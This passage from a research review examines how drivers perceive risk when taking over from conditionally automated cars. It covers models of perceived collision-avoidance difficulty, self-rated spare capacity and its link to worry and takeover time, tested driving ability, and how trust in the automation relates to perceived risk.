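| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAD | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Regression formula | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Probabilistic risk field | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Driving risk field | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

PCAD's advantage is that it works for both kinds of event, and the last two columns are the best evidence for this. The regression formula's 0.88 is misleading because the formula ranked the events in that test well, but its predictions were typically off by 7.7 points out of ten, compared with 2.4 for PCAD. He and colleagues think the results support the idea that drivers judge difficulty, since people are bad at estimating the probability of rare events. This is plausible, but participants in the obstacle experiment rated how much steering effort they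 needed. That is very close to what PCAD calculates, so the good fit there is weaker evidence about perceived risk.

PCAD is much less accurate for individuals, with a typical error of about 2.3 points for a single rating in both sets of data. Much of its success with merging vehicles also depends on its allowance for uncertainty. Without that, it explained only 58% of the variation in the average ratings. According to He's thesis, uncertainty about what other vehicles would do was also important in the larger study of 105 motorway events, as was distance. But the neural network in that study outperformed two formula-based models, including PCAD.

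The experiments barely tested the speed weight, α, because the cars in each one travelled at similar speeds. For the merging events, the model explained at least 80% of the variation with any α from 0 to 2.5, where 0 gives speed no weight. This part of the model is therefore essentially an assumption.

The researchers also did not confirm that PCAD follows perceived risk from moment to moment. They had continuous ratings from a pressure sensor on the steering wheel but chose not to use their timing, because participants seemed to press in a fixed pattern whatever the actual level of risk. This also casts doubt on the risk curves that He and colleagues later reconstructed partly from the same recordings.

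The model doesn't account for surprise or for more than one other road user. He and colleagues acknowledge that an obstacle that appears suddenly is frightening partly because it is unexpected, and the same is presumably true of what a driver sees when looking up from a film. Because the model considers only one other road user, it can count a small sideways movement as an easy escape even when there is a truck in the next lane. In the merging experiment, participants couldn't make such a movement because they weren't allowed to steer.

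A car could compute PCAD from its own sensors, which already estimate the distance and speed of nearby vehicles. Each calculation took 3 to 7 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The car could then choose manoeuvres that people find less alarming, one of the uses He and colleagues suggest, or estimate how risky a takeover will seem before requesting it. But some requests don't involve another vehicle. If the lane markings disappear on an empty road, PCAD gives a perceived risk of zero, even if the driver feels at risk.

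### Danger measured without asking drivers

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had drivers take over control in a simulator but did not ask them how risky it felt. Thirty people watched videos on a tablet while their Level 3 car followed another at 80 km/h, with a headway of 2, 3 or 4 seconds (about 44, 67 or 89 metres). When the takeover request came, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Each combination occurred once in clear weather and once in fog with 140 metres of visibility, so each person took over 18 times.

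The researchers analysed the 360 takeovers in which the car ahead braked, and called a takeover high-risk if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at any point. More than half were high-risk, and 12 ended in a collision. Compared with a 2-second headway, the odds of a high-risk takeover were 45% lower at 3 seconds and 81% lower at 4 seconds. The odds were 2.8 times as high when the car ahead braked at 4 m/s² rather than 2 m/s². Drivers who first braked had much lower odds than those who first steered or accelerated. The analysis appears to treat the 360 takeovers as independent, although each driver contributed 12, so these figures are less certain than they look.

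Headway and braking thus affect measured danger in the same direction as they affected ratings in the merging experiment. This suggests that ratings follow measured danger reasonably well when the hazard is always a vehicle ahead. Roche's finding that takeover ratings correlate with time to collision also suggests this.

Ratings diverge from time to collision when the hazards differ. The time to collision was the same for the frog and the deer, but drivers were right to rate the deer as more dangerous, because time to collision does not reflect what the car would hit. A gap between ratings and vehicle data is therefore not always the driver's error.

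In Peng and colleagues' study, fog did not significantly affect the measured danger or how quickly people took over. This is probably because the car ahead was never more than about 89 metres away, so drivers could still see it and its brake lights. Thicker fog might have had an effect.

The result also doesn't show how fog affects perceived risk. Fog could make a takeover feel more dangerous even if the time to collision is the same, or less dangerous by making the car ahead seem further away. When that car braked gently from 3 or 4 seconds ahead, more drivers accelerated in fog than in clear weather, although the effect of fog on drivers' responses to gentle braking was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Peng and colleagues suspect that the drivers who accelerated in fog had misjudged the distance. Asking drivers to rate the risk after each takeover would have helped to distinguish these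 possibilities.

### Whether higher perceived risk brings earlier or harsher takeovers

In the four-obstacle experiment, drivers took over faster for the dangerous obstacles (3.10 seconds) than for the harmless ones (3.46). But they took over more slowly for moving obstacles (3.59 seconds) than for static ones (2.97), even though they rated the moving ones as more dangerous.

The drivers also pressed a button as soon as they understood the situation, which took 1.86 seconds for moving obstacles and 2.19 seconds for static ones. They then waited longer before acting when the obstacle was moving. Meteier and colleagues suggest that they needed time to judge where the animal was going, which makes sense because steering left doesn't help if the deer is also going left. Drivers turned the wheel 57 degrees for static obstacles and 42 degrees for moving ones, so a higher danger rating did not go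 with harsher steering either. The statistics for takeover time and steering cover only about 36 of the 88 participants, presumably because many had not taken over for every obstacle.

Urgency seems to affect what drivers do after they accept control more than how quickly they accept it. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, drivers pressed the takeover button after about 3.1 seconds, whatever the car ahead was doing. They then took another 5.3 seconds on average to steer or use a pedal if that car kept its speed, but only 2.7 seconds if it braked hard. This fits the near-reflex first response that Liang and colleagues describe, although Peng and colleagues did not ask drivers how dangerous the situation seemed.

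Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, compared two hazards that called for different manoeuvres. In their simulator, 38 drivers took over because either a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car was blocking the left lane. They drove with no other task, during a conversation and during a memory test. The pedestrian event took about 15 seconds from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared, and the crash took about 8.6 seconds. Drivers also braked harder on average for the pedestrian (3.3 m/s²) than for the crash (2.1 m/s²). The conversation and the memory test had no significant effect on either measure.

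Drivers may have braked harder for the pedestrian than for the crashed car because they had little choice but to stop, whereas they could change lanes to pass the car. The harder braking therefore doesn't show that they found the pedestrian more frightening. Azimi and colleagues asked drivers about workload, not perceived risk, and the workload ratings did not differ reliably between the two hazards.

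Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to prevention*, included risk perception in a model of takeover time. They recorded 44 drivers taking over on urban expressway ramps in a simulator, and used eye movements to estimate workload and perceived risk. Higher workload lengthened takeover time, particularly where the scene looked safe but demanded a lot of thought. The type of ramp and events such as cut-ins also changed how risky the takeovers were. The model could predict a risky interaction with another vehicle up to 0.78 seconds before it began.

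Estimating perceived risk from eye movements is a serious limitation here. A driver may stare at a merging truck out of fear, or because they need to watch it to merge. Shao and colleagues also found that aggressive drivers took over faster than cautious ones but were less stable afterwards. Aggressive drivers probably feel less at risk, though eye movements can't establish this. If they do, some of the fastest takeovers come from the least worried drivers.

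## The driver's view of their own ability, and driving skill

Two drivers can rate the danger of the same hazard at the same distance quite differently. In He's merging experiment, a formula based mainly on gap and braking predicted average ratings closely but individual ratings only roughly. Part of the difference between drivers may come from how well they think they can cope. Drivers who rate their ability highly relative to the demands of the takeover worry less about having an accident. It is much less clear whether their confidence causes them to worry less, or whether they are actually safer.

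### Demand and capability

Ray Fuller's task-capability theory compares what a driving task demands with what the driver can manage at that moment. Demand depends on things like speed, traffic and the time available. Capability depends on skill, but also on how alert and attentive the driver is. The difference between them is the driver's spare capacity:

Spare capacity = capability − task demand

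If the demands of driving exceed the driver's capability, the driver is likely to make mistakes or lose control. According to the theory, drivers try to prevent this by keeping a margin between the two that feels safe. Someone who finds a wet, winding road difficult slows down, which lowers the demand and restores the margin.

Takeovers make this kind of adjustment harder. A person who is already driving can often slow down before the task becomes too difficult. After a takeover request, the driver has to handle the whole task at once, at a speed the car set, and may be less capable because they were reading a moment ago.

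The PCAD model of perceived risk also draws on Fuller, but it calculates only how difficult a crash is to avoid. Given the same positions and speeds, it predicts the same perceived risk for a learner and a racing driver. To explain why people differ, researchers also need a measure of capability, and the simplest is to ask drivers how capable they think they are.

### Measuring spare capacity with eight statements

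In *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2024), drivers rated eight statements after each takeover, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are about capability: the driver anticipated what would happen next, responded promptly, could adjust speed effectively, could change lanes fluently and could keep enough distance from other cars. The other three are about demand: the takeover was mentally demanding, the takeover was visually demanding, and the time left was short. Spare capacity is the average capability rating minus the average demand rating, so it can range from −4 to +4.

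Suppose a driver takes over on an empty road and rates the capability statements 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, averaging 4.0. Their demand ratings are 2, 3 and 1, averaging 2.0. Subtracting demand from capability gives a spare capacity of +2.0. In dense traffic, the same driver's capability ratings average 3.0 and their demand ratings average 4.0, so spare capacity falls to −1.0. A more confident driver in the same traffic might also rate demand at 4.0 but rate their capability at 4.6. Their spare capacity would be +0.6, and on Fuller's account they should feel less at risk than the first driver.

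The subtraction gives a point of capability the same weight as a point of demand, which is convenient but arbitrary. It also gives the same score to a driver who copes very well with a hard takeover (5 minus 4) and one who copes poorly with an easy takeover (2 minus 1). The result is the driver's own estimate of their spare capacity, which may be wrong.

In the experiment, drivers rated demand higher and their own capability lower when traffic was denser, and also when a memory task they did before the request was harder. The memory task lowered capability ratings most clearly in dense traffic. Liang and colleagues suggest that in lighter traffic drivers had enough spare capability to handle the distraction. Because the experimenters set both the traffic and the task, the changes in ratings can be read as effects of them, not just correlations.

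### Nine takeovers each for 57 drivers

The same experiment provides the most detailed evidence on how perceived ability relates to perceived risk. The participants were 33 men and 24 women with an average age of about 38. They had driven about 5,800 km on average in the past year, and some had not driven at all. Frequent drivers were therefore probably less common in this group than among buyers of Level 3 cars.

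Each participant practised for at least ten minutes and then took over from the car nine times in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until two crashed vehicles blocked its lane. When it was seven seconds (about 194 metres) away from them, it beeped three times and displayed a text asking the driver to take over. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash, return to the right lane and switch the automation back on.

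The nine takeovers combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of the memory task. A blue box appeared in a series of positions, and in the two harder versions the driver pressed a button when its position matched the one shown one or two steps earlier. The easiest version required no memory. Participants experienced the combinations in different orders, and the takeover request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started.

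Liang and colleagues analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. They dropped 16 in which the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that enabled manual driving, and another 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. Their measure of perceived risk was the five-point agreement item on worry about a traffic accident during the takeover. They then tried to predict each answer from three sets of information:

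- **Driver characteristics.** There were 14 of these, including age, gender, years of driving, distance driven in the past year and self-rated driving skill. The rest included a 16-statement score for takeover skill and scores for trust, risk attitude and takeover style.
- **Situation awareness.** This set combined four self-ratings, such as how alert the driver had been before the request, with 13 measures of eye movements in the 30 seconds before it.
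- **Spare capacity.** This set contained the capability and demand ratings and 12 measures of where the driver looked between the request and the lane change.

### How boosted trees make predictions

The researchers used XGBoost, a program that predicts by combining many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions and assigns a number to each final group.

If the average worry rating is 2.5, the program might start by predicting 2.5 for every takeover. The first tree could then lower the prediction when spare capacity was above 1 and raise it otherwise. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors. If predictions are still too low for drivers with poor takeover skill, for example, it could raise them. The final prediction is the starting value plus many such corrections. The method can pick up curved relationships and combinations of inputs that a simple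 formula would miss, but nobody can read the result the way they can read He's regression formula.

A model like this can fit the data it was built on almost perfectly, so researchers need to test it on other data. Liang and colleagues divided the takeovers into ten parts, built the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

They reported two measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. If four predictions miss by 0, 1, 1 and 2 points, the mean absolute error is 1.0 and the RMSE is 1.22.

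The researchers calculated importance scores to see which inputs the predictions relied on. An input scores highly if questions about it greatly reduced the error while the program was building its trees. The scores add up to 1 however well the model predicts, and they do not show whether a higher value of an input raises or lowers the prediction.

SHAP values show whether each input raised or lowered a prediction. The method assigns each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. If the average prediction is 2.5 and the prediction for one takeover is 3.8, the SHAP values might be +0.9 for low spare capacity, +0.5 for low takeover skill and −0.1 for high trust. These values explain how the model reached 3.8, but they don't show what made the driver worry.

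### What predicted worry

Predicting perceived risk from driver characteristics alone gave an RMSE of 1.135 points on the five-point scale. Adding situation awareness reduced the RMSE to 0.987, while adding spare capacity instead reduced it to 0.840. Adding both gave 0.837, which was not significantly better than adding spare capacity alone. The mean absolute error followed the same pattern, falling from 0.893 with driver characteristics alone to 0.666 with spare capacity added. Two other tree-based programs gave similar results.

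The table gives the RMSE for perceived risk and five other outcomes. The rows use different units, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Outcome | Driver characteristics only | With situation awareness | With spare capacity | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 1.135 | 0.987 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 5) | 1.044 | 0.874 | 0.656 | 0.659 |
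| Time to press the takeover button (s) | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.613 |
| Takeover time (s) | 1.308 | 1.235 | 1.154 | 1.125 |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1.041 | 1.049 | 1.010 | 1.009 |
| Hardest braking (m/s²) | 3.389 | 3.301 | 2.944 | 2.949 |

Situation awareness helped predict how quickly drivers pressed the button, but spare capacity did not help significantly. Spare capacity mattered more for worry, satisfaction and braking. Situation awareness may have added so little beyond spare capacity because the two overlap. One of the four awareness ratings, "spare attention", is the attention a driver had available minus the attention the situation demanded, which is close to spare capacity.

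The next table gives the importance scores from the final models of perceived risk and minimum time to collision. A dash means the final model did not include that input.

| Input | Perceived risk | Minimum time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare capacity | 0.302 | – |
| Capability | 0.181 | – |
| Trust in the automation | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Takeover skill | 0.061 | 0.117 |
| General driving skill | 0.053 | – |
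| Reckless takeover style | 0.048 | 0.139 |
| Anxious takeover style | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| Task demand | 0.046 | – |
| Distance driven in past year | 0.036 | 0.173 |
| Angry takeover style | 0.029 | 0.117 |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.154 |
| Use of driver assistance | 0.028 | 0.112 |
| Gender | 0.025 | – |
| Risk attitude | 0.024 | – |
| Years of driving | 0.024 | – |

If all 15 inputs in the risk model had mattered equally, each would have scored 0.067. Only spare capacity and capability scored clearly higher. Trust ranked third, at about 0.067. The low score for task demand is misleading, because demand is also part of the spare capacity score. The scores for spare capacity, capability and task demand are better read together, and they make up 53% of the total.

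The SHAP values show that the model predicted less worry when drivers rated their spare capacity and capability higher, as Fuller's theory predicts. It also predicted less worry when they rated their driving skill and takeover skill higher, and both skill ratings ranked above trust by SHAP value.

### Two ratings from the same questionnaire

Drivers rated their capability and their worry in the same questionnaire after the takeover, so a clumsy lane change could have affected both ratings. The satisfaction results make this more likely, since spare capacity reduced the error for satisfaction by 37%, more than for worry, and capability alone had an importance of 0.551. The capability ratings therefore seem to partly reflect how well drivers thought they had just done.

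The statements about capability and worry also overlap in wording. A driver who doubts that they kept enough distance from other cars has nearly said that they were worried about hitting one. But a general habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the result, because it would raise both ratings, and in the model one fell as the other rose.

Drivers' eye movements did little to predict perceived risk. In Liang's (2026) thesis from this project, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the final risk model includes only one of the 12 gaze measures, and it ranks near the bottom. For predicting steering, however, the most important input was the time drivers spent looking at the side mirrors. Spare capacity thus predicted perceived risk mainly through drivers' self-reports.

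Another problem with the takeover skill score is that drivers filled in the characteristics questionnaire after all nine takeovers, and many of its statements describe what had just happened. One skill statement is "I did not cause risks to myself and the cars around me," and the anxious-style score includes "I felt nervous when I was taking over car control." Someone who had been frightened several times would presumably score lower on skill and higher on anxiety. These scores, like the trust score, may therefore partly result from the takeovers, even though the analysis treats them as traits that drivers brought with them.

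Still, the ratings were related to how people drove. Drivers who reported less spare capacity also braked harder, which the simulator recorded independently of the questionnaire. Their ratings of spare capacity and capability were the two most important inputs for predicting how hard they braked. But the relationship could run either way, since a driver who has just braked hard may well conclude that they weren't coping.

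An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking drivers, before the request, how capable they feel. It could also change their confidence without changing the traffic, for example by telling some of them that they had done well in practice. If those drivers then perceived less risk than the others, confidence would be a cause of lower perceived risk.

### How good the predictions are

The model based on driver characteristics had an RMSE of 1.135 on a five-point scale. Whether that is better than guessing the average rating every time depends on how much the ratings varied, because the RMSE of that guess equals the standard deviation of the ratings, which Liang and colleagues do not report. If drivers had used all five answers equally often, the standard deviation would be 1.41, and the model would be comfortably better than guessing. If half the answers had been 2 and half 4,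 it would be 1.0, and the model would be worse.

Whatever the standard deviation was, adding spare capacity removed about 45% of the squared error that remained with driver characteristics alone. Adding situation awareness removed about 24%.

However, the comparison puts driver characteristics at somewhat of a disadvantage. A person's age and mileage are the same in all nine takeovers, so a model that uses only such characteristics must predict the same worry on an empty road as on a crowded one. Drivers rated their spare capacity separately for each takeover, and those ratings partly reflect the traffic. In Liang's thesis, traffic density and the memory task together explained 18% of the variation in spare capacity, 13 driver characteristics explained 20%, and all of these together explained 39%. Density was the most important single input.

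Some of the improvement from spare capacity could therefore come from its reflecting how busy the road was. Including density and the memory task in the baseline would have tested this, but the risk models left them out. Liang and colleagues varied traffic and asked drivers about risk after every takeover, but they do not report average worry at each density, so their results don't show whether dense traffic makes takeovers feel riskier.

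It is also unclear how the researchers divided the data for testing. They don't describe keeping all of one driver's takeovers in the same part. If they assigned takeovers at random, the model would usually have been tested on drivers whose other takeovers were mostly in the data used to build it. An exact combination of age, mileage and skill scores is almost enough to identify a driver, so the model could learn that a particular 43-year-old tends to answer 4 without learning anything about 43-year-olds in general.

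This would make the models look more accurate than they would be for new drivers. It probably helps the characteristics-only model most, since its only inputs are characteristics that can identify individual drivers. The advantage of spare capacity might then be even larger for new drivers, but nobody can tell from the published errors. Liang has made the experiment's data public, so other researchers may be able to repeat the analysis and test the models on drivers left out of the training data.

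Another result fits the name-tag explanation. After each takeover, drivers also used a slider to show how many seconds they would add to or subtract from the time they had been given. Driver characteristics predicted the answers to within about 2.3 seconds. Adding spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction, which is surprising because one of the demand statements is that the time left was short. Liang and colleagues conclude that stable traits determine how much time people want. But the result would look the same if each person moved the slider by a similar amount every time and the model could identify them from their characteristics.

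### Measured danger follows a different pattern

Spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction of minimum time to collision, reducing the RMSE by about 3%, from 1.041 to 1.010 seconds. Drivers' opinions of how well they coped were thus strongly related to how worried they were, but only very weakly to how close they came to a crash.

This is probably the most useful contrast in the study, because it suggests that a driver can feel safe without having a larger margin. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the minimum is a single moment, whereas drivers may have worried about the whole lane change.

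Distance driven in the past year and age had the highest importance scores for predicting minimum time to collision, at 0.173 and 0.154. These are only modestly above 0.125, the equal share for each of eight inputs. The model may also predict little, which is hard to judge because Liang and colleagues do not report how widely the times varied. Older drivers tended to keep a longer time to collision. Drivers with low mileage split into two groups, one with longer times and one with shorter times. After seeing the results, the researchers guessed that some inexperienced drivers took over cautiously and others abruptly.

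Self-rated takeover skill scored lower than mileage as a predictor of objective performance, but higher as a predictor of worry. The researchers take this as a sign that objective measures of experience better predict objective performance. The difference is in the expected direction, but 57 drivers are too few to establish a ranking of eight overlapping characteristics.

### Predicting takeover time

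Liang's thesis also compares spare capacity with driver characteristics as predictors of takeover time. This analysis, first published in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), uses 479 takeovers from the same 57 drivers, so it is not independent support for the findings on worry. It excludes years of driving because that nearly duplicated age.

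The remaining 13 characteristics explained 1% of the variation in takeover time. Spare capacity alone explained 13%, and adding the characteristics raised this to 14%, which was not a significant improvement. A driver's age, mileage and questionnaire scores therefore barely helped predict how quickly they would take over. Liang concludes that cars should monitor the driver's state from moment to moment instead of building detailed profiles.

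The thesis calls spare capacity a strong predictor and gives a simple formula for it:

Takeover time in seconds = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The formula gives 2.35 seconds at a spare capacity of +2 and 3.67 seconds at −2. It explains 96% of the variation in the average times of eight groups of takeovers, sorted by spare capacity. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers, and for a single takeover, 87% of the variation remains unexplained. A car that relied on this formula would therefore often be wrong about its driver.

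Even the 13% may be an overestimate, because one of the five capability statements is that the driver responded promptly. The score used to predict takeover time therefore already includes the driver's opinion of that time. Drivers also gave the ratings afterwards, too late for a car to use them. Liang proposes estimating spare capacity from signs a camera can detect, such as how much the driver looks at the road, but the thesis does not show that this would work in a real car.

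The averages point to a possible danger when demand is high and capability is low. In the 2024 analysis of the same experiment, takeovers at the highest demand and lowest capability took 6.6 seconds on average, nearly all of the seven seconds available. Few takeovers probably combined the two, so the exact figure is unreliable. But these drivers would have had almost no time left to change lanes, and it would be hard to call their worry exaggerated.

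### Years and mileage

Driving experience seems to have only a small direct effect on perceived risk. In He's formula, extra years with a licence lowered the danger rating only slightly. In the takeover experiment, distance driven and years of driving had importance scores of 0.036 and 0.024 for predicting worry, both well below the score each predictor would have if all were equally important.

Experience may still matter. It could reduce worry by making people feel more capable, in which case it would add little to a model that already includes capability. There is little evidence for this, though. Mileage, driving frequency and general driving skill all contributed little to Liang's predictions of spare capacity. An anxious takeover style and trust contributed far more, but the takeovers themselves may have influenced those scores.

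Experience is more clearly related to how well people take over. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments and find that experienced drivers consistently took over better than novices, but not faster. Age explained only a small part of the differences in performance, and results for gender were contradictory. The lack of a speed advantage fits Liang's finding that driver characteristics hardly predict takeover time.

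### Self-rated skill and tested ability

Liang and colleagues suggest that drivers' assessments of their own skill may be inaccurate, and recommend using objective measures alongside them. In their experiment, the drivers who wanted more time to take over tended to rate their general driving skill highly, even though they drove less often and covered shorter distances. Few participants called themselves inexperienced, although some had barely driven in the past year. The general skill question was also a crude measure, with only three possible answers (inexperienced, intermediate and experienced).

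Schnebelen and colleagues tested ability directly. They gave 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 about an hour and a half of tests covering working memory, planning, suppressing a response, switching attention, and several skills that combine vision with movement. In another part of the session, each driver made one critical takeover in a simulator.

The car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while the participant read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved left and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. At the same moment, the car issued its takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and after three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot. To avoid a crash, the driver had to move between the two cars, slow down and change lanes behind both, or brake to a stop.

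The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver hit nothing. Their best model correctly classified 70.8% of the 113 drivers they analysed. Drivers were more likely to succeed if they had good spatial working memory, could follow a moving target accurately by hand and drove more kilometres a year. Working memory mattered most, perhaps because a driver who has seen two cars in the mirror must remember them when one disappears from view.

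Drivers who were better at suppressing responses crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers had concentrated harder on the reading and found it harder to switch to driving. This is possible, but the result needs to be replicated. An earlier experiment they cite also complicates the finding on memory, because drivers with better working memory took over better only when they had no other task. Drivers who did have another task benefited from mental flexibility instead.

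The 70.8% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. The scenario came from an earlier study in which 59% of drivers crashed. If a similar proportion crashed here, predicting a crash for every driver would have been right about 59% of the time. The researchers also compared several models and reported the most accurate one, so its accuracy may be partly due to chance. They excluded five drivers, some of whom lost control or did not respond to the request, so the analysis leaves out a few of the worst takeovers.

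Even so, tested ability and yearly mileage were related to collisions, a more serious outcome than a short time to collision. This suggests that recent driving helps, although the study is correlational and people who drive a lot may differ in other ways. Liang and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether it helps, because mileage was the most important input for minimum time to collision, but some low-mileage drivers had longer times and others had shorter ones.

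Schnebelen and colleagues compared drivers' abilities with their collisions, but not with how capable they felt or how much risk they perceived. Liang and colleagues measured drivers' opinions of their own ability and their perceived risk, but didn't test their abilities. Neither study can show whether the drivers who feel most capable have the abilities that prevent crashes. If they don't, some drivers will stay calm in takeovers they are likely to handle badly, and a low risk rating won't mean that a driver is safe. To find out, researchers would have to test drivers' abilities, ask how capable they feel before any takeover, and then record their risk ratings and how close they come to crashing.

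## Trust in the automation

People who trust an automated car less generally see more risk in using it, but that correlation doesn't show which comes first. The few relevant experiments suggest that a car's mistakes both lower trust and raise perceived risk. There is little evidence that trusting the car more makes the same event seem less dangerous.

### General, learned and situational trust

*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) starts from Hoff and Bashir's model, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Learned trust is trust in a particular system, which people base partly on news reports or the owner's manual and revise as they use the car. Situational trust is trust at a given moment, such as while the car overtakes a truck in the rain.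 Someone can have a lot of learned trust in their car and still not trust it at a particular set of roadworks.

Researchers measure dispositional trust with a questionnaire before participants encounter the car. For learned trust, many use 12 statements that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, such as whether the system is dependable or deceptive. Comparing the answers from before and after a drive shows how the drive changed learned trust. Twelve statements are too many to answer during the drive, so researchers often measure situational trust with a single question, such as how much the driver trusts the system right now.

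Researchers can also use the six-item Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving after each event. The dissertation *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (2020) provides some evidence that situational trust is distinct from other kinds of trust. But Walker and colleagues complain that researchers use "situational" and "learned" interchangeably. Razin and Feigh's *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023) describes a proliferation of trust questionnaires, some much better validated than others.

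Even people's answers about automated cars in general can change quickly. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 people who each took four short simulator drives in a Level 3 car that started to tailgate the vehicle ahead. Before the drives, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but about an hour later 28% did. A questionnaire filled in after a series of alarming takeovers therefore can't be treated as a record of the trust people arrived with. This applies to the trust score in Liang and colleagues' model of worry, which came from such a questionnaire.

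Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with the automation. Walker and colleagues point out that trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A driver who trusts the car may still watch the road out of habit, and an exhausted driver may hand control to a car they don't much trust.

### Trust scores that already include risk

Some of the correlation between trust and perceived risk comes from the questionnaires, because the six-item trust scale includes a statement about risk. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) gives the wording of the scale, which includes "I trust the automation in this situation" and "The situation was risky". The other four statements are about how well the car performed and whether the person could have done something else meanwhile.

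Suppose heavier traffic raises a driver's answer to the risk statement by three points out of seven, but their opinion of the car stays the same. Their average trust score still falls by half a point, because high risk counts as low trust. Perceived risk scales can also partly measure trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) used one that includes the car's reliability, which is a large part of what people mean by trust. In the merging experiment, He avoided this problem by asking one question about danger and another about trust.

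### How trust and perceived risk could be related

A driver who trusts the car might see a hard-braking truck as less dangerous because they expect the car to deal with it. Alternatively, the fright could make the driver trust the car less. Or the truck's braking and the car's late response could affect both trust and perceived risk, without either influencing the other.

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker argue that people need trust only when there is risk or they believe there is. On an empty test track at walking pace, it hardly matters whether someone trusts the car. They also distinguish situational risk, which comes from circumstances such as traffic, from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular system. They report that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. That is close to true by definition, since thinking it is dangerous to depend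 on a car is nearly the same as not trusting it. It is harder to say how trust relates to situational risk.

A correlation between ratings after a drive is compatible with all of these ideas. To separate them, experimenters have to change one thing at a time:

| Possible relation | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust lowers perceived risk | Trust, while traffic and the car's driving stay the same | More trusting drivers rate the same event as less risky |
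| Perceived risk lowers trust | Danger outside the car, while the automation drives equally well | Trust falls, mostly among drivers whose risk ratings rise |
| The same events change both | The car's mistakes, and separately trust or outside danger | Mistakes change both ratings, but changing one rating by other means leaves the other alone |
| Trust matters only where there is risk | Trust and danger, in every combination | Trust affects what drivers do in dangerous settings but not in safe ones |

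More than one of these explanations could be true. Takeovers also weaken the case for the first, because the driver has to handle the hazard after the takeover request. Believing that the car drives well is then less reassuring, unless the driver also believes that the request came early enough and that the car will keep steering until they are ready.

### Changing trust before the ride

*No Risk No Trust* (2019) is an early study of this question in automated driving and describes two experiments. In the first, participants judged risk in nine driving scenarios, and their ratings depended on the type of traffic and on whether vehicles behaved abnormally. In the second, the experimenters varied the risk of the situation and what participants heard beforehand about the automation's reliability. Trust was highest, and perceived relational risk lowest, when participants had heard that the system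 was highly reliable and the situation was low-risk. A description alone can therefore make people feel safer about depending on a car. But because relational risk is so close to trust, this doesn't show that the traffic itself looked less dangerous to them.

Avetisyan and colleagues came closer to testing that. They randomly divided 70 people, mostly young adults, into three groups. One group read that self-driving cars have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers, and watched a video about the risks. Another read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and watched a video about the safety benefits. The third group received no such information. The information had a large effect on learned trust, explaining about 43% of the variation in participants' ratings immediately afterwards.

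Everyone then watched recordings of two real robotaxi rides, in random order. One ride went smoothly. In the other, the car couldn't get through a construction zone, the remote support staff gave it incorrect guidance, and it didn't clearly explain why it needed help. After each ride, participants rated perceived risk and situational trust from 1 to 7. These were the averages:

| Information beforehand | Risk, smooth ride | Risk, ride with errors | Trust, smooth ride | Trust, ride with errors |
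| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | 3.94 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 3.22 |
| Safety benefits | 3.66 | 4.99 | 5.35 | 3.49 |
| None | 3.86 | 5.40 | 5.18 | 3.39 |

The errors raised perceived risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points and lowered trust by about 1.8 to 1.9. The information made little difference to either, and its effect on perceived risk was not significant (p = 0.555). So people who started with more trust perceived nearly as much risk as everyone else after watching the car drive.

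This is fairly good evidence that trust doesn't strongly lower perceived risk, but a weak effect is still possible. People who had heard about the benefits rated both rides as 0.2 to 0.3 points less risky than people who had heard about the risks, and with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Participants were also only watching a screen, and never had to control a vehicle or take over. Some may have rated their trust to match the script without changing their minds much.

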